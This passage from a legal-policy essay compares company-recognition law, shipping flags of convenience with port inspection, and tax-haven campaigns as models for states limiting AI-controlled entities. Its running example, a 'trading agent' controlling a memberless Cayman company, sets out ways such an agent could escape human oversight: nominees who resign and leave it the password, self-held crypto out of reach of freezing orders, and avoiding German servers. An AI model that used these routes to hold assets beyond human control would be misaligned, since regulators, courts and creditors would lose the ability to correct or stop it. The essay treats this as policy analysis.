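German courts still apply the real seat theory to companies from outside the Union. The leading case is the *Trabrennbahn* judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), *Urt. vom 27.10.2008* (2008). A Swiss stock corporation had ended a lease in Germany and sued to recover the land and unpaid rent. The appeal court had let it sue because it considered Swiss law close enough to European law. The BGH disagreed, because Switzerland had chosen to stay outside the European Economic Area, which extends freedom of establishment to countries such as Norway. An exception for Switzerland would also have forced judges to compare every other country's company law with European standards.

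The court treated the Swiss company as a German partnership, a form that needs no entry in a register, rather than as non-existent. The company could therefore sue, but its members became personally liable, without limit, for its debts. The BGH considered this a fair exchange, since a business that trades in Germany needs a way to enforce its rights. It also declined to adopt the incorporation theory for all foreign companies while the legislature was considering a draft law to do so, which never passed. In 2021 a Munich appeal court applied the seat theory to a British company that was run from Germany and had lost its protection through Brexit.

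This compromise works badly for an AI-controlled entity, because someone has to take the place of the partners. The Munich court's approach puts a company's sole owner in the company's place. If companies A and B were each other's sole members, A's assets would belong to B and B's to A, and the court would never reach a human. A Cayman foundation company with no members would have nobody to put in its place, and the court could not treat it as a German foundation instead, because those need official approval.

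Other European countries have moved towards the incorporation theory. *Company Law (International)* (Max-EuP 2012) describes Spain as arguably following it and Belgium as having put the real seat theory into its 2004 code, but Belgium switched to the incorporation theory in 2019. The German exception still matters because Germany has the Union's largest economy.

### Treaties that promise recognition

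No general treaty obliges countries to recognise each other's companies. The Hague Conference (HCCH), which drafts treaties on private law, concluded one in 1956. The HCCH's *Convention concerning the recognition of the legal personality of foreign companies* (1956) would have required members to recognise as of right any company, association or foundation that had registered in another member state and had its official seat there. It needed five ratifications to take effect. Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning the recognition of the legal personality of foreign companies*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three: Belgium, France and the Netherlands. Luxembourg and Spain signed but never ratified.

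Even if the convention had taken effect, a state that follows the real seat theory could have refused to recognise a company run from its own territory. The member states of what is now the European Union signed another recognition convention in Brussels in 1968, but it never took effect either, as Spain pointed out in *Überseering*.

A host also could not make Germany accept its charters by relying on two substitutes, the World Trade Organization's agreement on services and the European Convention on Human Rights. In the Swiss company's case, the BGH held that the services agreement gives companies no rights that they can enforce in a German court. The Convention protects only companies that already count as legal persons under the national rules on recognition.

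Bilateral treaties are much more useful. A 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany requires each country to recognise the legal status of the other's companies, which it defines to include almost any kind of association. In 2003 the BGH relied on it to recognise a Florida company that had moved its management to Germany. German courts may require some real connection with the United States, but they have not required much. A Wyoming LLC run by the trading agent would therefore have a far stronger claim to recognition in Germany than a Cayman foundation company, although the Cayman form suits the developer's plan better.

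### What one American state can refuse another

American states recognised each other's companies voluntarily, as a matter of comity, before constitutional law limited their power to refuse. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the Supreme Court held that a corporation exists only under the law that created it but can make contracts in other states unless those states object. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), it added that corporations are not citizens under the constitutional clause that protects citizens of one state when they visit another. Under these two rulings alone, Utah could exclude every Wyoming company.

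The Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states, now prevents most such exclusions. In *Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974), Mississippi's courts had refused to hear a Tennessee cotton merchant's claim because the merchant had not registered in Mississippi. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not close its courts to a claim arising from interstate trade.

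A Utah law that targeted only out-of-state companies would probably fail as well. Utah would have a better chance if it required every company doing business there, including Utah companies, to have an accountable human. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California keep its ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A company could still argue that a rule about its management burdens interstate trade more than a rule about what it sells.

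### Grounds for refusal

Courts that normally recognise foreign companies can refuse on public policy grounds, but they seldom do. They refuse only if recognition would lead to a result that conflicts with basic principles of their own law; disapproving of the foreign statute is not enough. A country that lets its own companies appoint nominees who sign whatever software proposes would find it hard to argue that the island company violates those principles. Utah would have an easier argument because it expressly bans recognising AI personhood.

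Evasion of local law is a more precise ground for courts and registries to rely on. Argentina, the would-be host, has used it against shell companies from other countries. Article 124 of its 1972 companies act treats a foreign company as a local one if it has its seat or its main business in Argentina. In September 2003 the Buenos Aires registry, the Inspección General de Justicia, began to require foreign companies that wanted to register to identify their members and show real business or assets abroad. Under a second resolution that year, the registry tracked one-off deals such as land purchases, because offshore companies had avoided registration by calling their purchases isolated acts.

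The trading agent's company might pass the assets test with $10 million in foreign investments, but it would fail the identity test if the registry insisted on finding a human behind its members. Offshore companies could still exist and sue at home, but these rules made a shell much less useful for doing business in Buenos Aires. A registry can loosen its rules much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and the government's draft company law would replace the act that these rules depend on.

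Registration requirements elsewhere are usually lighter. American states let an unregistered foreign company defend itself in court and generally treat its contracts as valid, but it cannot sue there over its local business until it registers and pays what it owes. Under the uniform LLC act, activities such as keeping a bank account or simply owning property do not count as "doing business", so a company that only held investments in a state might never have to register there.

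Land is easier for a state to protect. Iowa bars foreign businesses from buying farmland, with some exceptions, and Switzerland requires foreign companies to get permission before buying most homes. Laws like these apply to foreign companies whether or not an AI system runs them, so officials do not need to find out who makes the decisions. Iowa's law does not stop an American LLC controlled by an AI agent from buying farmland if the LLC has no foreign owners.

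### The trading agent's company in four courts

Suppose the developer chose a foundation company on the Cayman model. It has no members, and its directors are companies that the agent controls. A broker holds $2 million of the foundation company's money and refuses to pay it out, claiming that the foundation company does not exist. The table gives the likely position under present law. Germany has separate entries because the answer there depends on where a court thinks the foundation company is managed.

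| Court | Can it sue the broker? | Can it own land? | Can it open a bank account? | Can it defend its assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Probably | Yes, after filing details of its owners or officers | Only if the bank accepts a named human | Yes |
| Germany, managed from the island | Probably | Yes, after a similar filing | Only if the bank accepts a named human | Yes |
| Germany, managed from Germany | Doubtful, since it has no partners | Very doubtful | Unlikely | Uncertain, though creditors may still sue it |
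| Delaware | Yes | Generally | Only with a named human | Yes |
| Utah | Probably, after registering if it does business there | Probably | Only with a named human | Probably |

In England the company would produce expert evidence that it exists under Cayman law, and the court would very probably accept it. The company would need a solicitor, who must check its identity. If the solicitor finds no beneficial owner, British money-laundering rules allow the solicitor to record a senior manager instead. Since 2022 foreign entities that want to register as landowners have also had to declare their beneficial owners, or their managing officers if they have none. A managing officer can be another company, but the filing must then include a human contact.

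Under the seat theory, a German court that found the company was managed from the island would apply island law and reach much the same result as the English court. If it found that the company was managed from Germany, the company would face the problem of the missing partners. A well-advised agent would therefore avoid German servers and a German nominee.

Of the four, Delaware recognises foreign entities most readily. Under its LLC act, the law of the place of formation governs a foreign LLC's internal affairs, and Delaware may not refuse to register the company because that law differs from its own. Its courts treat corporations similarly. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a California rule on shareholder voting to a Delaware corporation, even though California claimed the right to regulate companies that did most of their business there.

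In Utah, the broker's lawyer could argue that the state's ban on AI personhood covers the company, though the ban does not mention companies. If the developer had used a Wyoming LLC instead, the lawyer would also have to explain why Utah is allowed to bar its courts from hearing a claim that arises from interstate trade.

Recognition does not oblige any bank to accept the company as a customer. A federal rule that took effect in 2018 requires American banks to record at least one individual with significant responsibility for managing a company that opens an account. The memberless company would need a human nominee for this role, as it would to deal with the solicitor and the land registry. A willing nominee would therefore solve more of the trading agent's problems than recognition of the company on grounds of comity.

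### Who loses when a court refuses recognition

A court may hurt the company's creditors by declaring that the company does not exist. Suppose the company has $10 million in a local bank and owes $5 million to customers and suppliers. The developer, who has no other assets, personally owes $15 million to other people. If the court recognises the company, its creditors receive the full $5 million. If the court decides that the money still belongs to the developer, creditors owed a total of $20 million must share the $10 million, and the company's creditors get only half of what they are owed. The other $2.5 million goes to the developer's personal creditors, who may never have dealt with the agent.

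Creditors could do even worse if the court found no owner. In England, ownerless property generally passes to the Crown, so the customers might have to ask the government for money they could have claimed from the company.

Lord Templeman took his statement of the rule on foreign corporations from *Lazard Brothers v Midland Bank* (1933), in which the House of Lords faced a related problem. Lazard had won an English judgment against a Moscow bank and tried to collect from money that Midland held for that bank. The Lords found that the judgment was void because Soviet decrees had dissolved the Moscow bank years before Lazard sued it.

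English insolvency law now offers a way round this. A court can wind up a foreign company that has enough connection with England, even if its home state has dissolved it. A human liquidator, supervised by the court, collects the English assets and pays the creditors. Winding up the island company would take its English money out of the agent's control without a ruling that the company had never existed.

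The developer's own creditors have a different remedy, because the developer gave the company $10 million and received nothing in return. English courts can reverse such a transfer if its purpose was to put assets out of creditors' reach. Most American states also let creditors undo a transfer that left the giver insolvent, usually within four years. A developer who paid every debt before leaving would be safe from these claims.

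Courts can also hold people liable while still recognising the company. A customer could sue the developer for releasing a dangerous agent, or sue a nominee who knowingly helped it commit fraud. Piercing the corporate veil would help little, because the judge would find software or another company behind it.

All these remedies require assets or people within a court's reach. A bank that receives a freezing order will stop payments at once, but a liquidator who takes over a company with crypto tokens also needs the password, which the agent may have and has no obvious reason to hand over. A court that suspects the tokens are about to move can order an exchange to freeze them, but only if the agent keeps them on an exchange.

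## What flags of convenience in shipping show

For about a century, shipowners have been choosing which country's law governs their ships. They do this through open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and whose flags critics call flags of convenience. Countries that objected tried to restrict the choice of flag and largely failed. They did better when they inspected ships entering their ports, whatever their flag. A state that limits AI asset ownership could copy this approach only if AI-controlled entities also have to pass through somewhere it controls.

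### How a ship gets its nationality

No country governs the high seas, so international law gives each ship the nationality of the country whose flag it may fly. On the high seas, normally only that country can enforce the law on board. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships. A registry can therefore sell its flag to owners who have never visited the country, much as a host jurisdiction could sell charters to AI-controlled entities.

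The trade in flags of convenience began with Panama. In 1922 the American owner of two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, moved them to the Panamanian flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners followed to escape American wages and crewing rules. By the late 1940s some owners had tired of Panama's fees and unstable politics, and in 1948 Liberia opened a rival registry under a law that American businessmen helped to write. The registry charged by the size of the ship, did not tax foreign owners' profits and let them hire crews from any country.

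At the start of 2026, the world's merchant ships could carry 2.5 billion tons, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Ships flagged in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 44% of the total. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Many ships also have managers in a third country. Companies in Cyprus manage more than a fifth of the ships that owners hand to outside managers, according to Cyprus Mail's *What the world's biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026).

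### Attempts to restrict the choice of flag

In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed that other states should have to recognise a ship's nationality only if the ship had a "genuine link" to its flag state. Governments kept the requirement for a link in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas but dropped the words about recognition. The current Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, also requires a genuine link. Neither treaty defines the term or sets a penalty for lacking such a link.

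In 1997, Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that had been supplying fuel to fishing boats off Guinea's coast. Guinea argued that a state cannot control a ship without authority over its owner or operator, so Guinea did not have to recognise the tanker's nationality. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). It held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge a registration. A state that finds evidence of poor control can report it to the flag state, which must investigate.

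The ruling resembles the European Court of Justice's decision in *Centros*, since in both cases the owners' reasons for choosing a country did not entitle another state to disregard the registration. The ruling does not bind courts that deal with companies, but it suggests that a state that limits AI asset ownership would gain little from requiring a "real connection" between a company and its host country unless it defined that connection and specified what happens without one.

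The United Nations (1986) tried to supply those details in a Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. A flag state would have had to make owners and operators easy to identify, and to provide for its own nationals to take part in owning or crewing its ships. If the shipowning company was based elsewhere, it would have needed a local representative who could answer lawsuits and meet the owner's responsibilities.

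The United Nations convention on ship registration needs 40 member states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage before it takes effect. The treaty record, United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires* (1986), lists 15 members. Liberia joined in 2005, but Greece, Japan and China never did. Britain called for the convention's revival in about 2023, according to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds.

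Even if the convention had entered into force, it would not have guaranteed that a human was accountable for each ship. It defines an owner as any natural or juridical person listed on the register, and the local representative can also be a company. If the trading agent's island company bought a ship, it could register itself as the owner and hire a local firm as its representative, and the public record might still not identify anyone who controlled the ship.

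Trade unions had more success through direct pressure. The International Transport Workers' Federation began its campaign against flags of convenience in 1948. It wanted ships to return to their owners' national flags, which did not happen, and better pay for the crews. In December 1958 its members boycotted ships under flags of convenience for several days. Later, dockers in sympathetic ports held up individual ships whose owners had not signed a wage agreement that the federation accepted. A ship that cannot unload loses money every day, so many owners signed and paid their crews more to keep using the ports. These agreements now cover crews on thousands of ships, and since 2003 the federation has negotiated the main one with groups of employers.

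### Inspection in port

Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships in its ports and can detain them. It can do this without disputing a ship's nationality because the port is its own territory. European authorities had agreed on a narrow version, mainly covering crews' living and working conditions, when the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned supertanker with a Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany in March 1978. Public anger over the oil spill led governments to add safety and pollution to the checks, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding* from the international ports association IAPH. Fourteen countries signed the resulting Paris MoU in January 1982. It now has 27 members, including Canada, although Russia's membership is suspended (Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*). Eight similar agreements cover other regions.

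The system works in five steps:

1. Inspectors enter their findings in a shared database. A ship keeps the same identification number for life, so a new name or flag does not erase its record.
2. The database rates each ship's risk from its age, type and history, and from the records of its flag and its managers. High-risk ships come due for inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. Members must inspect any ship that is overdue.
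3. If inspectors find a serious danger, they detain the ship until the owner repairs it.
4. If members detain a ship repeatedly, they can ban it from every port in the region.
5. Each year the members publish a white, a grey and a black list of flags, based on the last three years' detentions. A ship can qualify as low risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an audit by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

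Paris MoU members made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found defects in 9,879 of them, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times and banned 19.

The lists compare each flag with a detention rate of 7% and allow for chance. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if its ships have more detentions than

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)

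and on the white list if they have fewer than the same expression gives with both plus signs changed to minus. Liberia had 6,319 inspections, so the two limits were 476 and 408 detentions. Its ships had 276. Paris MoU's *2025 Performance lists* (2026) includes only flags with at least 30 inspections, because a smaller sample would say little about the flag.

The table shows the results for seven flags from 2023 to 2025. The average rate for all flags was about 4%.

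| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

### No better treatment for outsiders

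A flag state might try to protect its ships by refusing to sign the safety treaties that inspectors enforce. The Paris MoU prevents this by requiring members to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships whose flag state has not joined a treaty (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1996). An inspector in Rotterdam therefore applies the same safety standard to every ship. *What is the "no more favourable treatment" clause* (Lo Piccolo, 2022) explains for the Bahamas registry that the rule is meant to avoid putting ships from ratifying countries at a competitive disadvantage.

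This rule largely explains why inspection succeeded where the registration convention failed. The convention depended on flag states agreeing to restrict their own business, while inspection required only the participation of countries with ports. Fourteen countries were enough to start, and shipowners who wanted to trade with Europe had to comply whether or not Panama or Liberia approved.

The Tokyo MoU's *Memorandum Of Understanding On Port State Control In The Asia-Pacific Region* also includes the converse rule that a port state may not hold foreign ships to a higher standard than its own ships. A limiting state that followed the same principle could not require the island company to have a human with real power unless it required the same of its own companies.

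### Evidence that inspections work

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 874 repeated inspections and found that the number of reported defects was 63% lower at the next inspection. Some of that fall could be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result will tend to do better next time even with few repairs. Defects are also only a proxy for accidents.

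*Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* combined 183,819 inspections over six years with three sets of casualty records, and used logistic regression to estimate how inspection changed the probability of an accident. The effect was measurable for very serious accidents but not for lesser ones. Inspections may still prevent lesser accidents, because inspectors deliberately pick risky ships, which would tend to hide a real benefit.

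*Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* used data on more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, with inspection data from the United States and Australia. It estimated the average benefit of a port inspection at about $70,000 to $190,000 from the reduced risk of losing a ship entirely. None of these studies assigned inspections at random. They all found that inspection helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

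Recent detention rates are less encouraging. The rate in the Paris MoU region rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and Paris MoU officials could not trace the rise to any particular kind of defect. The Black Sea region's rate reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Better targeting can raise a detention rate even if ships are no worse, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how much standards have slipped.

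### Why the large registries cleaned up

Ships under a poorly rated flag face more inspections and delays, which is why Liberia's place on the quality lists is an important selling point, according to Blueconomy's *La Liberia conquista i mari* (2026). Panama returned from the Paris grey list to the white list in July 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* attributes the recovery partly to stricter screening of new registrations and to Panama's targeting of risky ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. That targeting would improve Panama's score even if its ships in other regions were no safer.

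The five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark out of 19 in a performance table released in January 2026 by the International Chamber of Shipping, an association of shipowners (MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026)). The Paris white list is not very demanding either. Its 7% benchmark is well above the average detention rate, so Panama qualifies even though its ships do worse than average. Even so, competition between registries did not keep pushing safety lower, contrary to what LoPucki's account of charter competition would suggest, because poor safety cost owners money in port. Registries kept competing over tax, where ports imposed no such cost.

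Panama's recent losses show how quickly pressure from one large country can hurt a registry. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) reports that Panama's fleet shrank by 15% in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the decline came from Panama's decision to stop accepting tankers and bulk carriers older than 15 years. But Chinese authorities had also begun to inspect Panamanian ships more closely after Panama removed operators linked to a Hong Kong company from two canal ports. Some Chinese leasing companies required a change of flag as a condition of financing new ships.

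Owners increasingly looked to Liberia and the Marshall Islands instead, and both fleets grew by 8.7% in the same period. China had punished one open registry and sent business to two others. A state that limits AI asset ownership should expect the same displacement if it pressures only one host of AI-controlled entities.

### Tankers that stay out of port

Port inspections miss ships that don't call at the inspecting countries' ports. This gap widened after December 2022, when Western governments capped the price at which their firms could help ship Russian oil. Traders assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers to carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The insurer Allianz has estimated the fleet at about 600 ships, or 17% of the world's tankers. These ships typically avoid the ports of countries that might detain them, and some transfer their oil to other ships at sea.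 Paris MoU officials warn that such vessels pass through members' coastal waters without being inspected.

As the large registries expelled these tankers, smaller ones took them. Gabon had authorised a company in the United Arab Emirates to run its registry in 2018, and by 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands' registry in 2024, although the government expected only NZ$66,000 a year from the whole registry. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on Gabon's contractor in July 2025, but it apparently kept working. Comoros, by contrast, took the power to issue certificates back from private operators.

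Inspectors still catch some bad ships under the weakest flags. The ten flags on the Paris black list accounted for about 5% of inspections from 2023 to 2025 but 20% of detentions. However, these figures cover only ships that came into port, so they cannot measure the condition of ships that stayed away.

Other owners use forged papers or registries that no government authorised. According to TradeWinds, the IMO heard in about 2023 that more than 100 ships were sailing under false flags. The IMO's legal committee has since been preparing non-binding guidelines on registration, partly to combat this fraud (UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025)).

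A false flag gives a shipowner less protection than valid registration in a lax state. Without valid registration, a ship is stateless, and any country may enforce its laws against it. A validly registered ship generally answers only to its flag state on the high seas, even if that state has no intention of policing it. Some international lawyers now argue that a flag state that knowingly shelters such tankers should lose this exclusive authority, but they have to explain why the *Saiga* ruling does not prevent this.

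A fraudulent company registry would leave an AI-controlled entity as exposed as an invalid Próspera charter would. A real charter from a state that does not vet applicants would be much more valuable to the trading agent.

### Which AI-controlled entities have to enter a port

An AI-controlled entity that trades through an established broker is like a container ship on a regular route. If the trading agent keeps its $10 million in a brokerage account in a limiting state, every trade goes through a firm the state licenses. The state can order that firm to freeze the account until the company produces an accountable human. A company that takes card payments from consumers also deals repeatedly with firms the state can reach. Land is even easier to control because, unlike a ship, it cannot leave after an inspection.

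An entity resembles the tanker offshore if it keeps crypto tokens in its own wallet, trades them on exchanges that run as software, and pays for its servers in tokens. In one respect it is harder to stop than the tanker, which aircraft can follow and which must eventually unload in some country's port. An entity that wanted only to trade tokens and keep running might never need a bank. It would still depend on whoever hosts its servers, but it could change providers far more easily than a tanker can find a new buyer for its oil. To turn its tokens into dollars, shares or land, it would have to deal with institutions that some country regulates, as any other company does.

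Some entities would make contact only once. For example, the developer could hire a nominee to open a bank account and then resign, leaving the agent to use the password. Port inspection works because ships return and a database records when each one is due for inspection. A bank that checked for a human only when it opened the account would not notice that the nominee had left.

Inspectors also have advantages at the port itself that a bank would lack:

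- **Identity.** A ship cannot shed its record, but an agent can cheaply replace its company with a new one that has no record.
- **Evidence.** An inspector can see a broken fire door. A bank officer who meets a human director cannot see whether that person or the software makes the decisions.
- **Numbers.** Paris MoU members inspect about 45 ships a day between them. Delaware alone registered more than 900 new entities a day in 2025.
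- **An agreed standard.** Inspectors enforce treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions that most shipping countries have accepted. No comparable treaty defines how much power a human must have over an AI-run company.

The last of these weakens the rule of no better treatment, because a state must have a common standard before it can apply one to outsiders. The second is probably the hardest to fix. The Paris lists could still offer a partial substitute for identifying each agent, since they rate flags as well as ships. Banks could treat every company from a badly behaved host as high risk, even if they could not tell which ones an AI system ran. That would burden honest companies from the same host, but also give them a reason to press their government for better rules, as owners of well-kept ships have.

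Port inspectors made Greek and Japanese owners repair their Liberian-registered ships but never tried to stop them from registering there, and the Liberian fleet kept growing. Similar checks on AI-run companies might protect their customers, but a company could pass every inspection and still leave the trading agent in charge of its $10 million.

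## What campaigns against tax havens achieved and where the money went

A bank deposit can move to another country in an afternoon, much faster than a ship, which needs days to reach another port. Since 1998 rich countries have used blacklists, treaties, fines on banks, automatic reporting and a minimum tax to try to stop their residents from hiding money in tax havens. The early campaigns mainly pushed money from one haven to another. The later ones left most of it offshore but let tax offices see far more of it. Banks report their foreign deposits every quarter, so economists can measure these movements more precisely than similar ones in shipping or company registration.

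### How small states beat the first campaign

In April 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on harmful tax competition. It listed four signs of a tax haven: little or no tax, no exchange of information with other governments, opaque rules, and companies with no real activity in the country. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 havens and gave them about a year to promise reform or face "defensive measures". Six more places, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, had stayed off the list by promising reform in advance.

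The havens replied that the OECD was not asking the same of its own members. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members with strict bank secrecy, had refused to endorse the 1998 report, and neither was on the list. Several havens promised to reform only if OECD members did too.

They also found allies in Washington. In May 2001 the new US treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew support for any attempt to tell other countries what their tax rates or tax systems should be. The OECD then stopped demanding real activity and asked only for transparency and information. By 2002 all but seven of the listed havens had made promises, which required little of them. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) notes that most havens declined to sign treaties on sharing tax information until 2008.

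J. C. Sharman's *Havens in a Storm* (2006) attributes the small states' victory mainly to their arguments. The OECD could not impose sanctions and relied on its reputation as a neutral source of expertise. It had to avoid looking like a club of high-tax countries bullying small ones, so the demand for a level playing field hurt it badly. The American withdrawal is the obvious rival explanation, but the two are hard to separate because O'Neill's objections overlapped with the havens'.

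Later events suggest a limit to Sharman's argument. Small states had resisted a campaign that lacked a believable threat, but in 2009 many of them gave way within days when the large economies threatened them together. A state that hosts AI-controlled entities could still make the charge of hypocrisy for as long as Delaware accepts a corporation without a human director.

### A tax that only evaders paid

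The European Union tried another method in July 2005. Its Savings Directive required banks in the member states and 15 offshore centres, including Switzerland, Jersey and the Cayman Islands, to report an EU resident's interest income to the resident's home country or withhold tax from it. Most of the offshore centres chose to withhold because this kept customers anonymous. The rate started at 15% and reached 35% in 2011, and three quarters of the revenue went to the customer's home country. Customers who let the bank report their interest paid no withholding tax, so the tax fell only on people who were hiding their interest.

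Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, compared EU residents' deposits in Switzerland with those of other foreigners, whom the tax did not affect. The EU-owned deposits fell by 30% to 40% relative to the others over two quarters, the one before the tax began and the one after. Deposits in Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man also fell, but somewhat less.

Much of the money seems to have gone to places and owners outside the directive. EU residents' deposits rose sharply in Macao and Panama, the only two centres outside the scheme for which Johannesen had data. Swiss deposits whose owners were Panamanian on paper also rose sharply. Whether the directive applied depended only on an account's immediate owner, so a French saver could escape the tax by putting the account in the name of a Panamanian shell company, without moving any money. American bans on AI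 personhood have a similar gap.

Johannesen also tested whether savers had brought money home. If they had, deposits from low-tax EU countries should have fallen the most, because repatriation costs an evader less when the home country taxes interest lightly. Deposits from those countries did not fall the most. The test is indirect, but its result is consistent with the evidence from Macao and Panama.

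### Twelve treaties for each haven

During the financial crisis, governments that had just rescued their banks were short of money and less patient with havens. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, declared that the era of bank secrecy was over and threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange tax information. The OECD listed 42 havens that fell short, and all of them committed to the target within five days. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

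Havens could easily meet the target of twelve treaties each without giving up much. Johannesen and Zucman count 52 havens and about 220 possible partner countries, so a complete network would need around 11,000 treaties. Twelve for each haven comes to 624, less than 6% of that. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing to help the countries losing revenue.

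The treaties were also weak. A tax office had to name the taxpayer and show good reason for its suspicion before it could ask for bank records. The United States made only 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

To find out what the treaties achieved, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks. The data gave the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, from late 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated the equation

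log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

for each pair of a country and a haven in each quarter. "Treaty" is 1 once the two have agreed to exchange information and 0 before that. The pair effect removes lasting differences, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect removes changes that hit every pair at once, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of β was −0.1156, which means that a treaty reduced deposits by 1 − *e*^(−0.1156), or about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, the evaders' own deposits fell by about 22%.

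Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each additional treaty a country signed was followed by a 1.2% rise in its residents' deposits in each haven with which it had no treaty, and no rise in havens with which it had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Deposits that banks hold with one another have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and the treaties had no effect on them. The paper also describes secret recordings of one of France's richest people discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts with her wealth manager. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty, the manager recommended moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The money returned to France only after the recordings became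 public.

Other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. An OECD working paper, *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, found a fall of around 10% in the early years of exchange on request. *Tax Evasion in New Disguise* (Menkhoff and Miethe, 2017) used data on 1,397 pairs of countries, later extended to the end of 2017. It found a larger initial fall of 27.5%, but the effect faded, and treaties signed after 2010 had none. Menkhoff and Miethe (2019) conclude that evaders found new ways to hide their money. A study that ended two years after a reform would have missed the fading effect, which is a reason for caution about early results from later campaigns.

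### Pressure on banks instead of havens

The United States pursued the banks. In May 2008 American authorities arrested a former banker from UBS, one of Switzerland's largest banks, on charges of helping US residents evade taxes. UBS eventually handed over information on thousands of American customers and paid $780 million to settle the case. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to similar conduct and agreed to pay $2.6 billion.

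In 2010, Congress turned this pressure into a general rule by passing the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which took effect in 2014. Every foreign bank must look for American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends.

FATCA did not need any haven's consent. Most international banks needed American investments, so they wanted to comply, but many would have broken their own countries' secrecy laws by doing so. Those banks therefore had a reason to ask their governments to change the laws, whereas in the first campaign a haven's banks had wanted their government to resist. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that FATCA agreements came to cover 113 countries.

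The method resembles port inspection, but few states could copy it. A foreign bank could hardly give up the dollar, but it might drop its customers from a country like Denmark rather than pay to report on them.

### Automatic exchange

Other governments wanted the information that havens were now sending to Washington. In 2014 the OECD and the G20 adopted the Common Reporting Standard, which works in four steps:

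1. A bank asks foreign customers where they are resident for tax. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also find out who controls it.
2. Each year the bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds of each account to its own country's tax office.
3. That office sends the data to the customer's home country.
4. The home tax office compares the data with the customer's tax return.

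The exchanges don't require anyone to suspect the customer first. They began in 2017, and 126 jurisdictions have now signed up (Euronews, 2026). Banks and other institutions reported 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to RegFollower's summary of the 2025 report by the Global Forum, which monitors the standard.

*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) measured the standard's early effect by comparing deposits in havens with deposits in other countries, which the standard should not have reduced. Using Bank for International Settlements data for 2014 to 2017, the paper found that the standard cut deposits in havens by 11.5%, or about $45 billion.

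Over the same period, deposits in the United States, the only large economy outside the system, rose by about $55 billion. The amounts are similar, but the data do not identify depositors, so they do not prove that the same people moved the same money. Still, the United States was attractive to anyone leaving a haven because it does not send reports under the standard and generally does not tax the interest that non-residents earn on American bank deposits.

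The table sets the four studies side by side.

| Campaign | Study | Fall in the deposits it targeted | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
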